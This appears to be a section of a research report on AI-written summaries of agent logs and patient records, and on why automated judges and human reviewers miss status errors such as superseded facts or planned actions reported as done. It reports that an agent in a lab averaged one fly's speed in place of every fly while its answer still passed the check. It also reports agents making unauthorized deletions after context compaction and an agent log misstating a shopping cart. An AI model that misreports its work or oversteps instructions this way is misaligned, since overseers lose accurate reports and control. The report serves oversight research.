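Judges often overlook problems that their instructions don't mention. In the experiment with planted flaws in security reports, Asgari and colleagues first asked judges for an overall verdict without a checklist. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had missed a finding. Two other Claude models passed 83% and 75% of them.

The content of a checklist also mattered more than the choice of judge. Hand-written checks passed at least 96% of correct reports, but checks written by a language model passed only 2% to 8%, mostly because they required things the task did not, such as advice on fixing the problem.

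The checklist Zhang and colleagues used to check whether events kept their meaning has codes for a lost negation, a lost expression of doubt, and a conditional or hypothetical statement presented as something that happened. It has no code for a statement that was accurate when written but overturned by a later entry. The questions about status below would cover the errors in the faulty summary of the invented log.

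| Question for the judge | Error it targets | What the judge has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary present as current or final anything that a later entry changed? | The backup and the failing tests | The last entry that affects each item |
| Does it present as done anything that the record only proposes, offers or schedules? | The message to the data owner | An entry showing that the action took place |
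| Does it present as planned or allowed anything that someone with authority forbade? | The deletion of the old table | The instruction, and any later withdrawal of it |
| Does it turn "found no evidence" into "did not happen"? | The exposed emails | How thorough the search was |

Some evidence suggests that direct questions help judges catch omissions. Fox and colleagues instructed the judge in their own evaluation product to report omissions. It then flagged 25.6% of the notes that were missing a fact, up from 13.1%, with no increase in false alarms. Asgari and colleagues used a checklist with an open question about whether a report mentioned every other real weakness. With that question, the judge caught every report that omitted a risk the checklist's author had not anticipated.

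However, the judge in the security experiment could compare each report with an inventory of the system, and an overseer rarely has an equivalent list of how everything stands at the end of a log. Asking a judge directly about a specific type of error can also fail. Zhang and colleagues' rubric had a specific code for giving a date to something that belonged under "before admission", but their judge still missed almost all of those errors. Neither Fox and colleagues nor Asgari and colleagues measured how well asking about superseded statements works.

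Each question added to an automatic check creates another chance to reject a correct summary. If ten questions each wrongly fail 5% of correct summaries, independently, only about 60% of correct summaries will pass all ten. Four well-chosen questions about status may therefore be more useful than a long general checklist.

Asking a model to tidy the checklist is risky. When Asgari and colleagues had models review their own checklists, the models deleted the open question about other weaknesses, calling it "vague", and the share of unanticipated omissions that the judge caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. Across all revisions, models deleted 186 checks, 78 of which had caught a flaw that every other check missed. A question about "anything that a later entry changed" is just as open-ended, so a model might delete it for the same reason.

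A more specific request to the judge would be, "For each item in the summary, quote the last entry that affects it." Like the fact lists, this would give the judge something to look for. A person could also see from the quotes if the judge had used the 10:02 entry for the backup and missed the one at 11:05.

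## What happens when reviewers rely on the summary

Automatic checks miss many status errors, so the person who reads the summary is often the last one who can catch them. Few researchers have tested how well people do this. In two experiments, reviewers missed between about a third and three-quarters of the known errors in AI-written answers and messages.

### Why a status error looks right

A status error is hard to see because the item is real and the sentence reads like a true one. Searching the record can even reinforce the error. For example, a suspicious overseer who searches the invented log for "backup" and stops at the first result, the completed backup at 10:02, will trust "The backup is fine" more than before.

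Links to the source don't help if they lead to the outdated entry. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Duke Health that answers questions about a patient's chart and cites the passage behind each claim. The researchers checked 187 claims in five answers by hand and confirmed six as unsupported. Two of the six were correct but lacked a proper citation. The rest included claims based on an old note that a more recent one contradicted. A doctor who followed the citation for one of these would find a real note that agreed with the claim.

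Errors that look odd are easier to catch, and a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. According to the same paper, omissions may be harder to identify because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

Fluent writing may also make readers less vigilant. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

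### Checking only what the summary lists as open

Suppose a record contains 200 issues, of which 20 are still open and 180 are resolved. The summary gives the wrong status for 5% of each group.

| | Summary lists as open | Summary lists as resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really open | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Really resolved | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

A reviewer with limited time will probably start with the 28 issues listed as open. Checking them against the record will reveal all 9 that were already resolved (false alarms), but not the one open issue that the summary lists as resolved (a false reassurance).

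The errors also mislead the reviewer about the summarizer. Nearly a third of the entries she checked were wrong, and every error exaggerated a problem. She might reasonably conclude that the summary is too cautious and that she can trust it when it lists a problem as resolved.

Skipping the longer, resolved list is reasonable, since only 1 of its 172 entries is wrong. Twenty random checks would find that entry about 12% of the time, and she would need 86 for an even chance. A check on the open list is about 55 times as likely to find an error, so a random check of the resolved list is equally worthwhile only if catching a false reassurance matters about 55 times as much as catching a false alarm. That could easily be true when the issue wrongly listed as resolved is an unreadable backup and the false alarms are about repaired tests.

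Feedback from such a reviewer can make the summarizer more dangerous. Suppose its developers respond to her complaints by making it quicker to label an issue resolved. The summarizer now reports 2 of the 180 resolved issues as open and 4 of the 20 open issues as resolved. Total errors have fallen from 10 to 6, and the number she finds has fallen from 9 to 2. But the number of open issues she never sees has risen from 1 to 4.

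These rates are illustrative, and in practice they probably differ between the two groups. A model that misses the entry settling an issue will produce false alarms, while reporting planned actions as done tends to produce false reassurance.

### Experiments with people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies from February 2026, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that can browse the web and run code.

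In the first study, participants worked alongside the agent. One of them asked it to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In another task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed.

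The second study compared three ways of summarizing an agent's finished run. Participants read a summary, with the full log available beside it, and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Type of summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's main steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
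| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart spared participants the log's repetitive detail, but they caught the fewest errors with it. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps shows only what the agent set out to do, so a reader who takes it as proof that each step worked makes something close to a planned-as-done error.

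The list's advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest. Each type of summary came with its own three tasks, so the list may have had easier ones. Participants also spent longer with the list and consulted the original log more often, eight times, compared with four for the flowchart. Some of the extra catches may have come from reading more of the log.

The researchers wrote these summaries by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account even where it was false. If the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the list also showed it as met. A reviewer who trusted the list would have made the same error.

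In the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the old interface to 77.1% with the new one, a difference of only two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from accepting more right answers. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6. With so few participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

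Many participants checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, but missed an error elsewhere. Those checks test whether the evidence shown is accurate, so they can't reveal a later page or log entry that the summary leaves out. Software has similar trouble finding what matters in a log, as the AgentMonBench scores showed.

### How people review agents at work

Participants in an experiment know they are supposed to look for errors. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, instead asked 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, what they do in their ordinary work. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked, and the few who looked at its logs or reasoning mostly skimmed.

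Several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. "I just look at the plan," one said. A developer who does this can mistake planned work for completed work even when no summarizer is involved. Another developer skimmed the agent's closing list of changes to see that it "did the right thing based on what it said". The agent wrote both the explanation and the list, so their agreement is weak evidence that the changes were correct.

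Some developers were more careful. One read and approved every line of code in serious projects, and others relied on test results, which at least come from running the program. Most gave their agents small tasks, whose results are less risky to skim than a log hundreds of pages long. The interviews describe these habits but do not measure how many errors the developers missed.

A correct result can hide a false account of the work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine tasks. In one task, an agent had to calculate the average speed of each fly in a video with a light on and with it off, then average the results across all the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the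 answer fell within the accepted range and passed the check.

The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. If they had read a summary based on the intended method, they would have believed that the agent had measured every fly, and the numbers would not have revealed the shortcut.

Reviewers cannot realistically read everything instead. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents took 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Passi and Singh also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

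An experiment with mammograms supports this concern, though participants rated images and did not review summaries. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

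### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Doctors reviewing a summary of their own patient's stay can check it against memory. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot on a 24-bed unit, which the researchers reported in *JAMA Network Open*. Every morning, 11 doctors received draft summaries of their patients' stays, which they could edit or ignore. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* adds that the tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and that doctors used its text for 57% of 384 discharges.

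Doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm even if nobody edited them, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm.

That one draft contained a status error. It stated that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment was already complete. The patient was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor who read only the draft would probably think the original infection was still under treatment, and might stop the oral drug once that infection seemed to have cleared. Independent reviewers later concluded that the draft posed no risk.

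The pilot shows that doctors can catch such errors, but not how often they miss them. The counts come from the doctors' own reports, so they exclude errors nobody noticed. The researchers' statement, quoted by TechTarget, that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review" is therefore true almost by definition. Also, 88 of the 100 rated drafts were ones doctors had chosen to use, and the rejected drafts may have been worse.

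The doctors believed that the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the hospital's computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. April Liang, a doctor and one of the researchers, found the drafts especially helpful for patients she had met shortly before discharge, because they included things she had not known. She knew these patients least, so she was probably also least able to notice errors in their drafts.

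In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested editing under time pressure at New York University. Ten trainee doctors edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had two summaries, one by a doctor and one by a model, and the trainees did not know which was which. They had ten minutes to read the chart and three to edit each summary.

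The trainees changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Senior doctors who then compared the edited versions rated the model's summaries as more complete, but also as containing more confabulations (unsupported statements). The remaining confabulations suggest that the trainees missed some errors, so the lighter editing may not mean that the model's drafts had fewer problems. The difference in ratings was about one point on a ten-point scale, and three minutes is very little time to edit a summary of a hospital stay.

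The clearest clinical test of whether reviewers catch errors used AI-written replies to patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed the errors in each faulty draft. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one message with an error. The errors included harmful omissions as well as false statements, but the published summaries give no separate figure for status errors.

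Drafts can also influence what doctors decide to write. In Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, GPT-4 drafted replies to questions from 100 simulated cancer patients. The replies doctors wrote on their own differed significantly in content from both the drafts and the replies doctors wrote with a draft's help. If a draft treats a resolved problem as current, a doctor might therefore correct a few words and still give advice based on the wrong status.

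### Reading a chart with sources attached

Some tools help readers get back to the record. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For half of the patients, the physicians also had a GPT-4o summary that listed the type and date of each source note at the end.

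The physicians answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with the summary available and 88.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were not clearly faster with it either. When they had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, and those answers were about as accurate as the ones for which they used the chart.

How much the reviewers trusted the summary depended on the question. They relied on it alone for 82.7% of answers about past heart procedures, but only 27.6% of answers about whether the patient had a reason not to take ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. Verma and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to confirm something the summary mentions than to trust that something it omits is also missing from the record. A reviewer who distrusts omissions is better protected than one who checks only the open issues. But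 a false reassurance can also be a positive statement, such as "The pneumonia has resolved", which this caution might not catch.

Physicians who had only the chart got about one answer in eight wrong, so having the full record does not guarantee accuracy. The results don't show whether physicians would catch errors in a summary, because the researchers did not plant any.

The Scout trial at Duke was larger. Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed ten tasks, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system. They worked 37.6% faster with Scout. Senior doctors who knew the cases, but not which method each person had used, judged the work done with Scout to be more complete and at least roughly as accurate.

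Participants had instructions to verify Scout's answers. The trial is good evidence that people can work from sourced summaries without losing much accuracy, but it cannot show whether they corrected many errors or Scout made few. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, whereas the interface with linked requirements seemed to make people more confident. Gao and colleagues suggest that searching a chart by hand gives people a sense of familiarity that reviewing an AI's answer does not.

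### What the studies measured

Researchers need to know where the errors are to measure what share of them reviewers catch, and most of these studies were not designed to measure this.

| Study | Known errors for reviewers to find | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, second and third studies | Yes | Errors caught and time taken; confidence in the third study |
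| Patient-message experiment, described by PC Med Project | Yes | Errors caught and doctors' opinions |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | No | Developers' accounts of their own habits |
| Passi and Singh | No | Individual cases observed in a laboratory |
| Stanford University pilot | No | Reported errors, potential harm, burnout and time |
| Small and colleagues | No | Amount of editing and ratings of the edited text |
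| Verma and colleagues | No | Accuracy of answers, time and satisfaction |
| Gao and colleagues | No | Quality of finished work, time and perceived workload |

Newer trials may not fill the gap. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomized trial of 284 outpatient physicians, with self-reported workload as the main outcome. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the hospital system plans a trial of how its tool affects note quality and the time spent on notes. A reviewer who accepts every draft could report a low workload and spend little time on notes.

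None of the studies in the table planted status errors in summaries of long records. A direct test would need to include both false alarms and false reassurances, because a reviewer could catch the first kind and still miss the second.

### Who answers for a signed summary

Official guidance generally makes the clinician who signs a note responsible for checking it, even if a model wrote the text. *Regulating the drafting fiction* analyses such guidance on AI scribes. One Australian document makes the clinician responsible for the summary's quality and accuracy. Manitoba's medical regulator requires its members to verify AI-generated content before it enters the patient's record. The paper argues that this safeguard is unstable because models change and people tend to accept what a machine suggests (automation bias).

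Many clinicians don't check everything they sign. In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used AI to write documentation verified 70% of its output on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had encountered errors checked more. The survey could not distinguish complacency from a sensible focus on the riskiest passages. Experience may also mislead reviewers who have only seen false alarms, because it gives them little reason to start checking the issues listed as resolved.

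Passi and Singh warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They argue that the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them should share responsibility for oversight. Builders should make it easier to connect a result with the work behind it. Organisations should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, expertise and authority to act on what they find, and should secure access to the relevant records after an incident.

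The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect this duty to clash with the shortcuts that developers described. An organisation could comply on paper by naming a person to approve an agent's work, but if that person sees only "The backup is fine", the approval depends on the summary being right.

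## What reduces status and negation errors

Developers can try to prevent these errors before a summary reaches an overseer. They can change the instructions for writing the summary, determine which entries are current before a model writes anything, or stop software from discarding important entries. All three approaches have produced large gains in tests, but most of those tests used artificial records, and few researchers counted status or negation errors separately.

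### Asking for status and negatives

In their study of AI scribe notes, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes on the same 25 consultations under successive sets of instructions. Experiment 3 told the model to include only what the transcript mentioned and gave it a template for the note. Experiment 8 kept that restriction but changed the template and added several requirements:

- a status for each problem: active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown;
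- all important negatives that the clinician had elicited, such as "the patient has no fever";
- a statement of whether the patient had any drug allergies;
- only physical signs, not symptoms, under examination findings.

In Experiment 5, the model instead extracted a list of short facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list.

| Errors in 25 notes | Experiment 3: earlier template | Experiment 8: status and negatives | Experiment 5: facts first |
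|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

The fall from four major hallucinations to one is weak evidence of improvement. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. The drop in omissions is harder to attribute to chance, but Experiment 8 changed many things at once, so the separate effects of the status field and the demand for negatives are unknown. The totals also combine all kinds of hallucination, so they don't show whether negation errors fell. Compared with the scribe's original prompt, Experiment 8 produced fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor.

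The same instruction to include negatives was part of a series of experiments in which the model filled in a structured form. Between the first and last versions, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, while hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. These instructions may therefore do more to recover missing information than to correct false statements. That would still help with status errors, since leaving out a reversal can make an old statement look current.

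Experiment 8 also had gaps. Its status field applied only to medical problems and had no label for "planned" or "withdrawn". The model had to include any management plan in the transcript under the plan heading, so it could list a splint that the doctor suggested and then rejected. The prompt also specified "single words, not sentences", which encourages compressed lists of negatives that are easy to misread.

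These instructions add little to the cost of running the model, but testing them was expensive because two doctors had to check every sentence of every note.

Fact lists help automatic checkers find omissions, but Experiment 5 had poor results. Perhaps the list separated statements from their context, so that a suggestion and its withdrawal became two unrelated facts. Asgari and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a newer model might do better. Extracting facts first can work, since the system that turned discharge summaries into dated timelines made few negation errors. Adding doctors' own sentences to the prompt as examples also made timing errors less common in emergency summaries, though nobody counted the errors.

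A prompt can't recover information that the software never retrieved. Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues (2026), in *EHRSummarizer*, propose labelling each part of a patient's record before a model summarizes it. The labels distinguish searches that found no entries from searches that failed, searches that were never run, and sources that the hospital's system does not offer. A summary could then report that the allergy list was unavailable, which would make readers less likely to assume that the patient had no allergies. Kazemzadeh and colleagues also warn that a prescription order does not prove that a patient is taking the drug. The paper presents a design but no measurements of its effect.

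### Settling what is current before a model writes

Asking a model for each item's status won't help much if it never connects a failed restore check with the earlier backup. Some systems try to connect the two when the later entry arrives.

Chao and colleagues, who built the STALE tests of implicit updates, found that this step can easily fail when they examined how the memory system LightMem stored messages that overturned older ones. In 60.5% of cases, the old entry was among the three that LightMem looked up, but the system classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Both old and new statements remained in storage, with nothing to show which was current.

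Their prototype, CUPMEM, reviews old entries whenever a new conversation arrives:

1. A model extracts possible changes in the user's situation and files them under a fixed set of topics.
2. The software gathers old entries that the changes might affect. It looks under the same topics, under related ones, and in a limited search of everything still active. News that the user has moved, for example, could lead it to entries about commuting.
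3. A model decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When someone asks a question, the system bases its answer on active entries and treats stale ones as history.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM scored 68.0% on STALE, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the history directly. It answered about 90% of direct questions correctly and rejected outdated premises in 75% to 78% of cases. But it took the change into account in only 32% to 43% of ordinary requests, such as one for a commuting plan.

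A summary could avoid some of this weakness by printing each stored item with its label, which is closer to answering a direct question. Recommending what to do next as well would be harder.

CUPMEM can miss an implicit update if it searches the wrong topics or if the model does not detect the connection. Chao and colleagues do not address updates that spread through several steps, which they leave to future work. CUPMEM could also make the opposite mistake and retire a fact that still holds, which STALE does not test. If that fact were a user's prohibition, an overseer might think the agent was free to act.

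The reviews require extra model calls whenever new information arrives. A hospital or software company would also need its own topics, because Chao and colleagues designed CUPMEM for conversations about everyday life.

Fan and colleagues describe a simpler method that needs no separate store. Before answering a question, the model lists every turn that set or changed the relevant items, in order and with turn numbers, and ends with their current values. It then answers using fixed rules. For example, later values replace earlier ones, and standing rules outrank past instances. The list can have at most 250 words, enough for a question about one item but not for a summary of 200 issues, so a summarizer would have to repeat the procedure for each item or small group.

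### Choosing by a fixed rule

When every entry has a reliable date or number, ordinary code can choose the newest. Reddy and Challaram (2026) proposed this for the MemoryAgentBench lists in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. In their two-step system, a model shortlists the relevant statements and code picks the newest. The system scored 93% on single facts and 41% on chains. The best published memory system had scored 54% on single facts, and none had exceeded 7% on chains.

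Most of the improvement came from finding the relevant statements in one step and choosing among them in another, so the title of Reddy and Challaram's paper overstates the fixed rule's contribution. In a later version, they had a model instead of code apply the same rule to almost identical shortlists. When a shortlist contained competing statements, the model was right 89.8% of the time and the code 95.6%.

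Code still has practical advantages. It makes the same choice every time, and a reviewer can see which statement it selected. It is also cheap, with all 4,400 model-based tests costing about $3 in total. But the method did no better than a direct answer on 45 LongMemEval questions. Some of these asked for a previous value or a calculation over time, which a rule that always returns the newest value cannot provide.

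*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes MemStrata, software that applies a fixed rule when it stores a fact. It splits each fact into a subject, a relation and a value. If a new fact has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, MemStrata retires the old value without calling a model. The tests used facts written to fixed templates. For ordinary language, the paper identifies fact extraction as the limiting factor.

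Fixed rules of this kind work only if the software can identify entries about the same item, and Murshed showed how badly name matching can fail when later entries use shorter names. Knock-on updates are harder still. A newest-wins rule would keep both a broken leg and a cycling commute as current, because they are different subjects.

The newest entry may also deserve less weight than an older one. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that a later timestamp does not make a claim true. The system it describes scores competing claims by their evidence and leaves near-ties unresolved, which is more useful to an overseer than a confident guess. A user's instruction needs a separate rule because its authority comes from who gave it, not from evidence.

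A fixed rule can also fail if the software doesn't store failures. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks in which the right tool changed without warning. After a complete reversal, a system that kept every old memory active succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% with no memory. A newest-wins system also scored 21.0%. It stored only successful attempts, so a failure with the old tool could not replace the earlier success.

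TEPA counts failures as evidence against a stored method, and it succeeded 95.0% of the time. It moves contradicted entries to an archive, where people can still inspect them. Its default settings require three supporting observations before it stores a method and at least three outcomes before it revokes one. Those thresholds make sense for a tool that an agent uses repeatedly, but an overseer should hear about an unreadable backup after one failed check.

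### Following the consequences of a change

An update can undermine conclusions that it doesn't mention. Suppose an agent has noted that a hotel has rooms, concluded that the hotel suits the trip, and decided to book it. The agent then receives a message that the hotel is sold out, which undermines the conclusion and the decision as well as the original note. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, handle such updates by recording which memories depend on which.

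| Record | Status after the message | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel has rooms | Superseded | The new message replaces it |
| The hotel suits the trip | Needs verification | It relied on the rooms being available |
| The agent decided to book the hotel | Historical only | The decision relied on that conclusion |
| The traveller prefers quiet rooms | Active | It does not depend on availability |

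A model compares the new message with existing memories and identifies which memory the message directly updates. The software then follows the recorded links and changes the status of everything that depended on that memory. After the failed restore check, the same method could mark the judgment "it is safe to delete the old table" as needing verification.

PACMI made 3 errors on 300 test questions, while the best alternative made 29. PACMI made 11 without the step that follows the links, but the difference between 3 and 11 could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually saw the new message and most of the affected records anyway. Following links might matter more in a long record, but this experiment did not test that.

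Most of the gain came from a step that checks the question for outdated assumptions and adds a correction to the prompt. Without this step, PACMI gave wrong answers to 50 of the 100 questions that contained outdated assumptions, up from 3. A plain request to summarize a log contains no such assumption, so this gain probably won't carry over to summaries.

The researchers also gave PACMI the correct links, which real records do not contain. PACMI would miss any implicit update whose link was absent. CUPMEM searches by topic, so it doesn't need links between individual entries. The PACMI test included a method based on CUPMEM, which answered 80% of questions correctly. That method did not follow knock-on effects, so its score is a poor guide to how CUPMEM itself would do.

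PACMI needs one model call for each update and up to one more for each question. In the test this came to 400 extra calls, compared with 100 for the other methods that used a model to update memories.

The experiment also shows why software should keep old values. One of the other methods had a model rewrite outdated memories in place. This method answered every question about the current state correctly but only 42% of those about the past, because rewriting had destroyed the earlier values. A doctor may need to know that a patient had pneumonia in March that has since cleared up, and an investigator may need to know what information an agent was relying on when it acted.

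Old values need dates and labels because undated ones can mislead a model that reads them alongside the current value. MemStrata keeps retired values in a ledger that tracks two times. Such ledgers usually store when a fact was true and when the system recorded it. Tracking both would help when a doctor copies last week's finding into today's note, because the finding would keep its old date even though the entry is new.

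### Keeping instructions out of the rewrite

Tracking what is current won't help if compaction then drops that information. The ConPACT study found that compaction summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. To test a remedy, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, copy any constraints from each user message into a separate list, which the software then attached to the compacted summary.

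| Type of history | Constraints kept: summary alone | Constraints kept: separate list | Constraints followed: summary alone | Constraints followed: list attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Online research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The test of whether a model followed a constraint had two possible answers, so a score of 54% is only slightly better than guessing. Telling the compactor itself to preserve constraints helped less, and the compactor still kept fewer than 40% of them in the chat histories.

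Extracting the separate list takes little time. For a history of 100,000 tokens, it took 0.03 seconds with one user message and at most about 13 seconds for chats, which averaged 257 user messages. Users can also help a little by marking an instruction as important. In the tool-use histories, this raised the share of instructions that one compactor kept from 9.1% to 22.0%.

An agent may still disobey an instruction in its context. In the email experiment, even with the instruction repeated immediately after compaction, unauthorized deletions occurred in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30.

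The list also needs maintenance. Under the study's definition, a constraint applies only until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. The basic procedure adds each new constraint to the list. If nothing removes or marks constraints that have lapsed, they will still appear to be in force. Each constraint therefore needs a time and a status, just as a medical problem does.

As a further safeguard, Shah and Kathrotia suggest having a model check after each compaction whether every listed constraint is still in the summary. A fixed rule would block or repair the summary if one is missing. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the cost of this check or how many real failures it would catch.

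### Removing old material without rewriting it

In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) replace the compaction summary with deleting old material in stages. As an agent works, it marks each stretch of work as exploration or action and records which exploration each action relied on. When the history grows too long, software removes material from the oldest completed actions, on the assumption that their effects remain in files. It removes exploration only after deleting every action that relied on it, and it never removes the user's messages.

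The user's 10:44 instruction not to delete the old table would therefore remain word for word. If the user later allowed the deletion, that message would remain too, and the agent would have both messages.

Semenov and Dorofeev ran 89 tasks with GPT-5.4 in one continuous session with a limit of 80,000 tokens. The agent scored 68.25%, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session, so removing old material did little harm to unrelated tasks. The test couldn't show whether the agent kept all the prohibitions it needed, because none of the tasks depended on an earlier one.

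They also compared the method with ordinary compaction on related tasks in three software projects. In the Linux kernel, compaction discarded details that the agent needed for the next task, so the agent had to explore the code again. The staged method kept those details, and its model costs were 23% lower across the projects. But they ran each method only once per project, and the agent using the staged method got stuck on the last Linux task until a person helped.

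The method depends on the agent labelling its work correctly. If the agent labelled the failed restore check as an action and the original backup as exploration, the software could delete the check but keep the report of a completed backup. The agent also writes a short description of each piece of exploration, which remains after the rest is deleted, so any status error in the description would remain too.

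Labeling also takes the agent extra work, and frequent deletions can prevent the model provider from reusing earlier computation. With a limit of about 50,000 tokens, tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to look up information again.

### The faulty summary, corrected

An overseer still needs a summary, even if the agent's own history is intact. A table could replace the faulty summary of the invented log, listing each item's status, the time of the evidence, the entry that decides the status, and any earlier entry that no longer holds.

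| Item | Status | As of | Deciding entry | Cancelled entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup of the old table | Unusable | 11:05 | Restore check: backup file unreadable | 10:02: backup completes |
| Tests | Resolved: all 48 pass | 10:52 | Test run: 48 of 48 tests pass | 10:31: 3 of 48 tests fail |
| Deletion of the old table | Forbidden | 10:44 | User tells the agent not to delete the old table | None |
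| Message to the data owner | Planned, not sent | 11:20 | Agent adds to its plan: notify the data owner | None |
| Exposure of customer emails | Not ruled out | 11:16 | Scan of one server's access log: no evidence of exposure | None |

The backup did complete at 10:02, but "cancelled" means that this entry is no longer evidence that the company has a working copy. The times also show how old the evidence is. The last test run was 28 minutes before the log ended, so an overseer might ask for another one before approving the migration.

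The format prevents some errors if software enforces it. The software could accept "sent" only when the row cites an outgoing message in the tool log. The summarizer could then no longer record a planned message as sent, although someone might still need to check that a sent message went to the right person. The summarizer also couldn't write just "The backup completed at 10:02", because "completed" would not be an allowed status for a backup.

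Other errors would still be possible but easier to see. If a row listed the deletion as approved, the user's instruction not to delete the table would be beside it. If a row listed exposure as ruled out, the reader would see that the evidence came from one scan of one server. In both cases, the reader could spot the error without opening the log.

An outdated status would take more work to catch. Suppose the summarizer missed the failed restore check and listed the backup as working, with 10:02 as the deciding entry. The row would be consistent and the citation would lead to a real entry. But the reader would know to search for "backup" in the entries after 10:02, and would find the failed check. This kind of search would work less well for a knock-on update, because the later entry might not name the item.

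The format does not show when a whole row is missing. For routine jobs, an organisation could require every summary to cover the same items, such as backups, tests, permissions, notifications and possible data exposure. The summarizer would have to write "not mentioned" for any item it could not find, so the overseer would at least know to ask about it.
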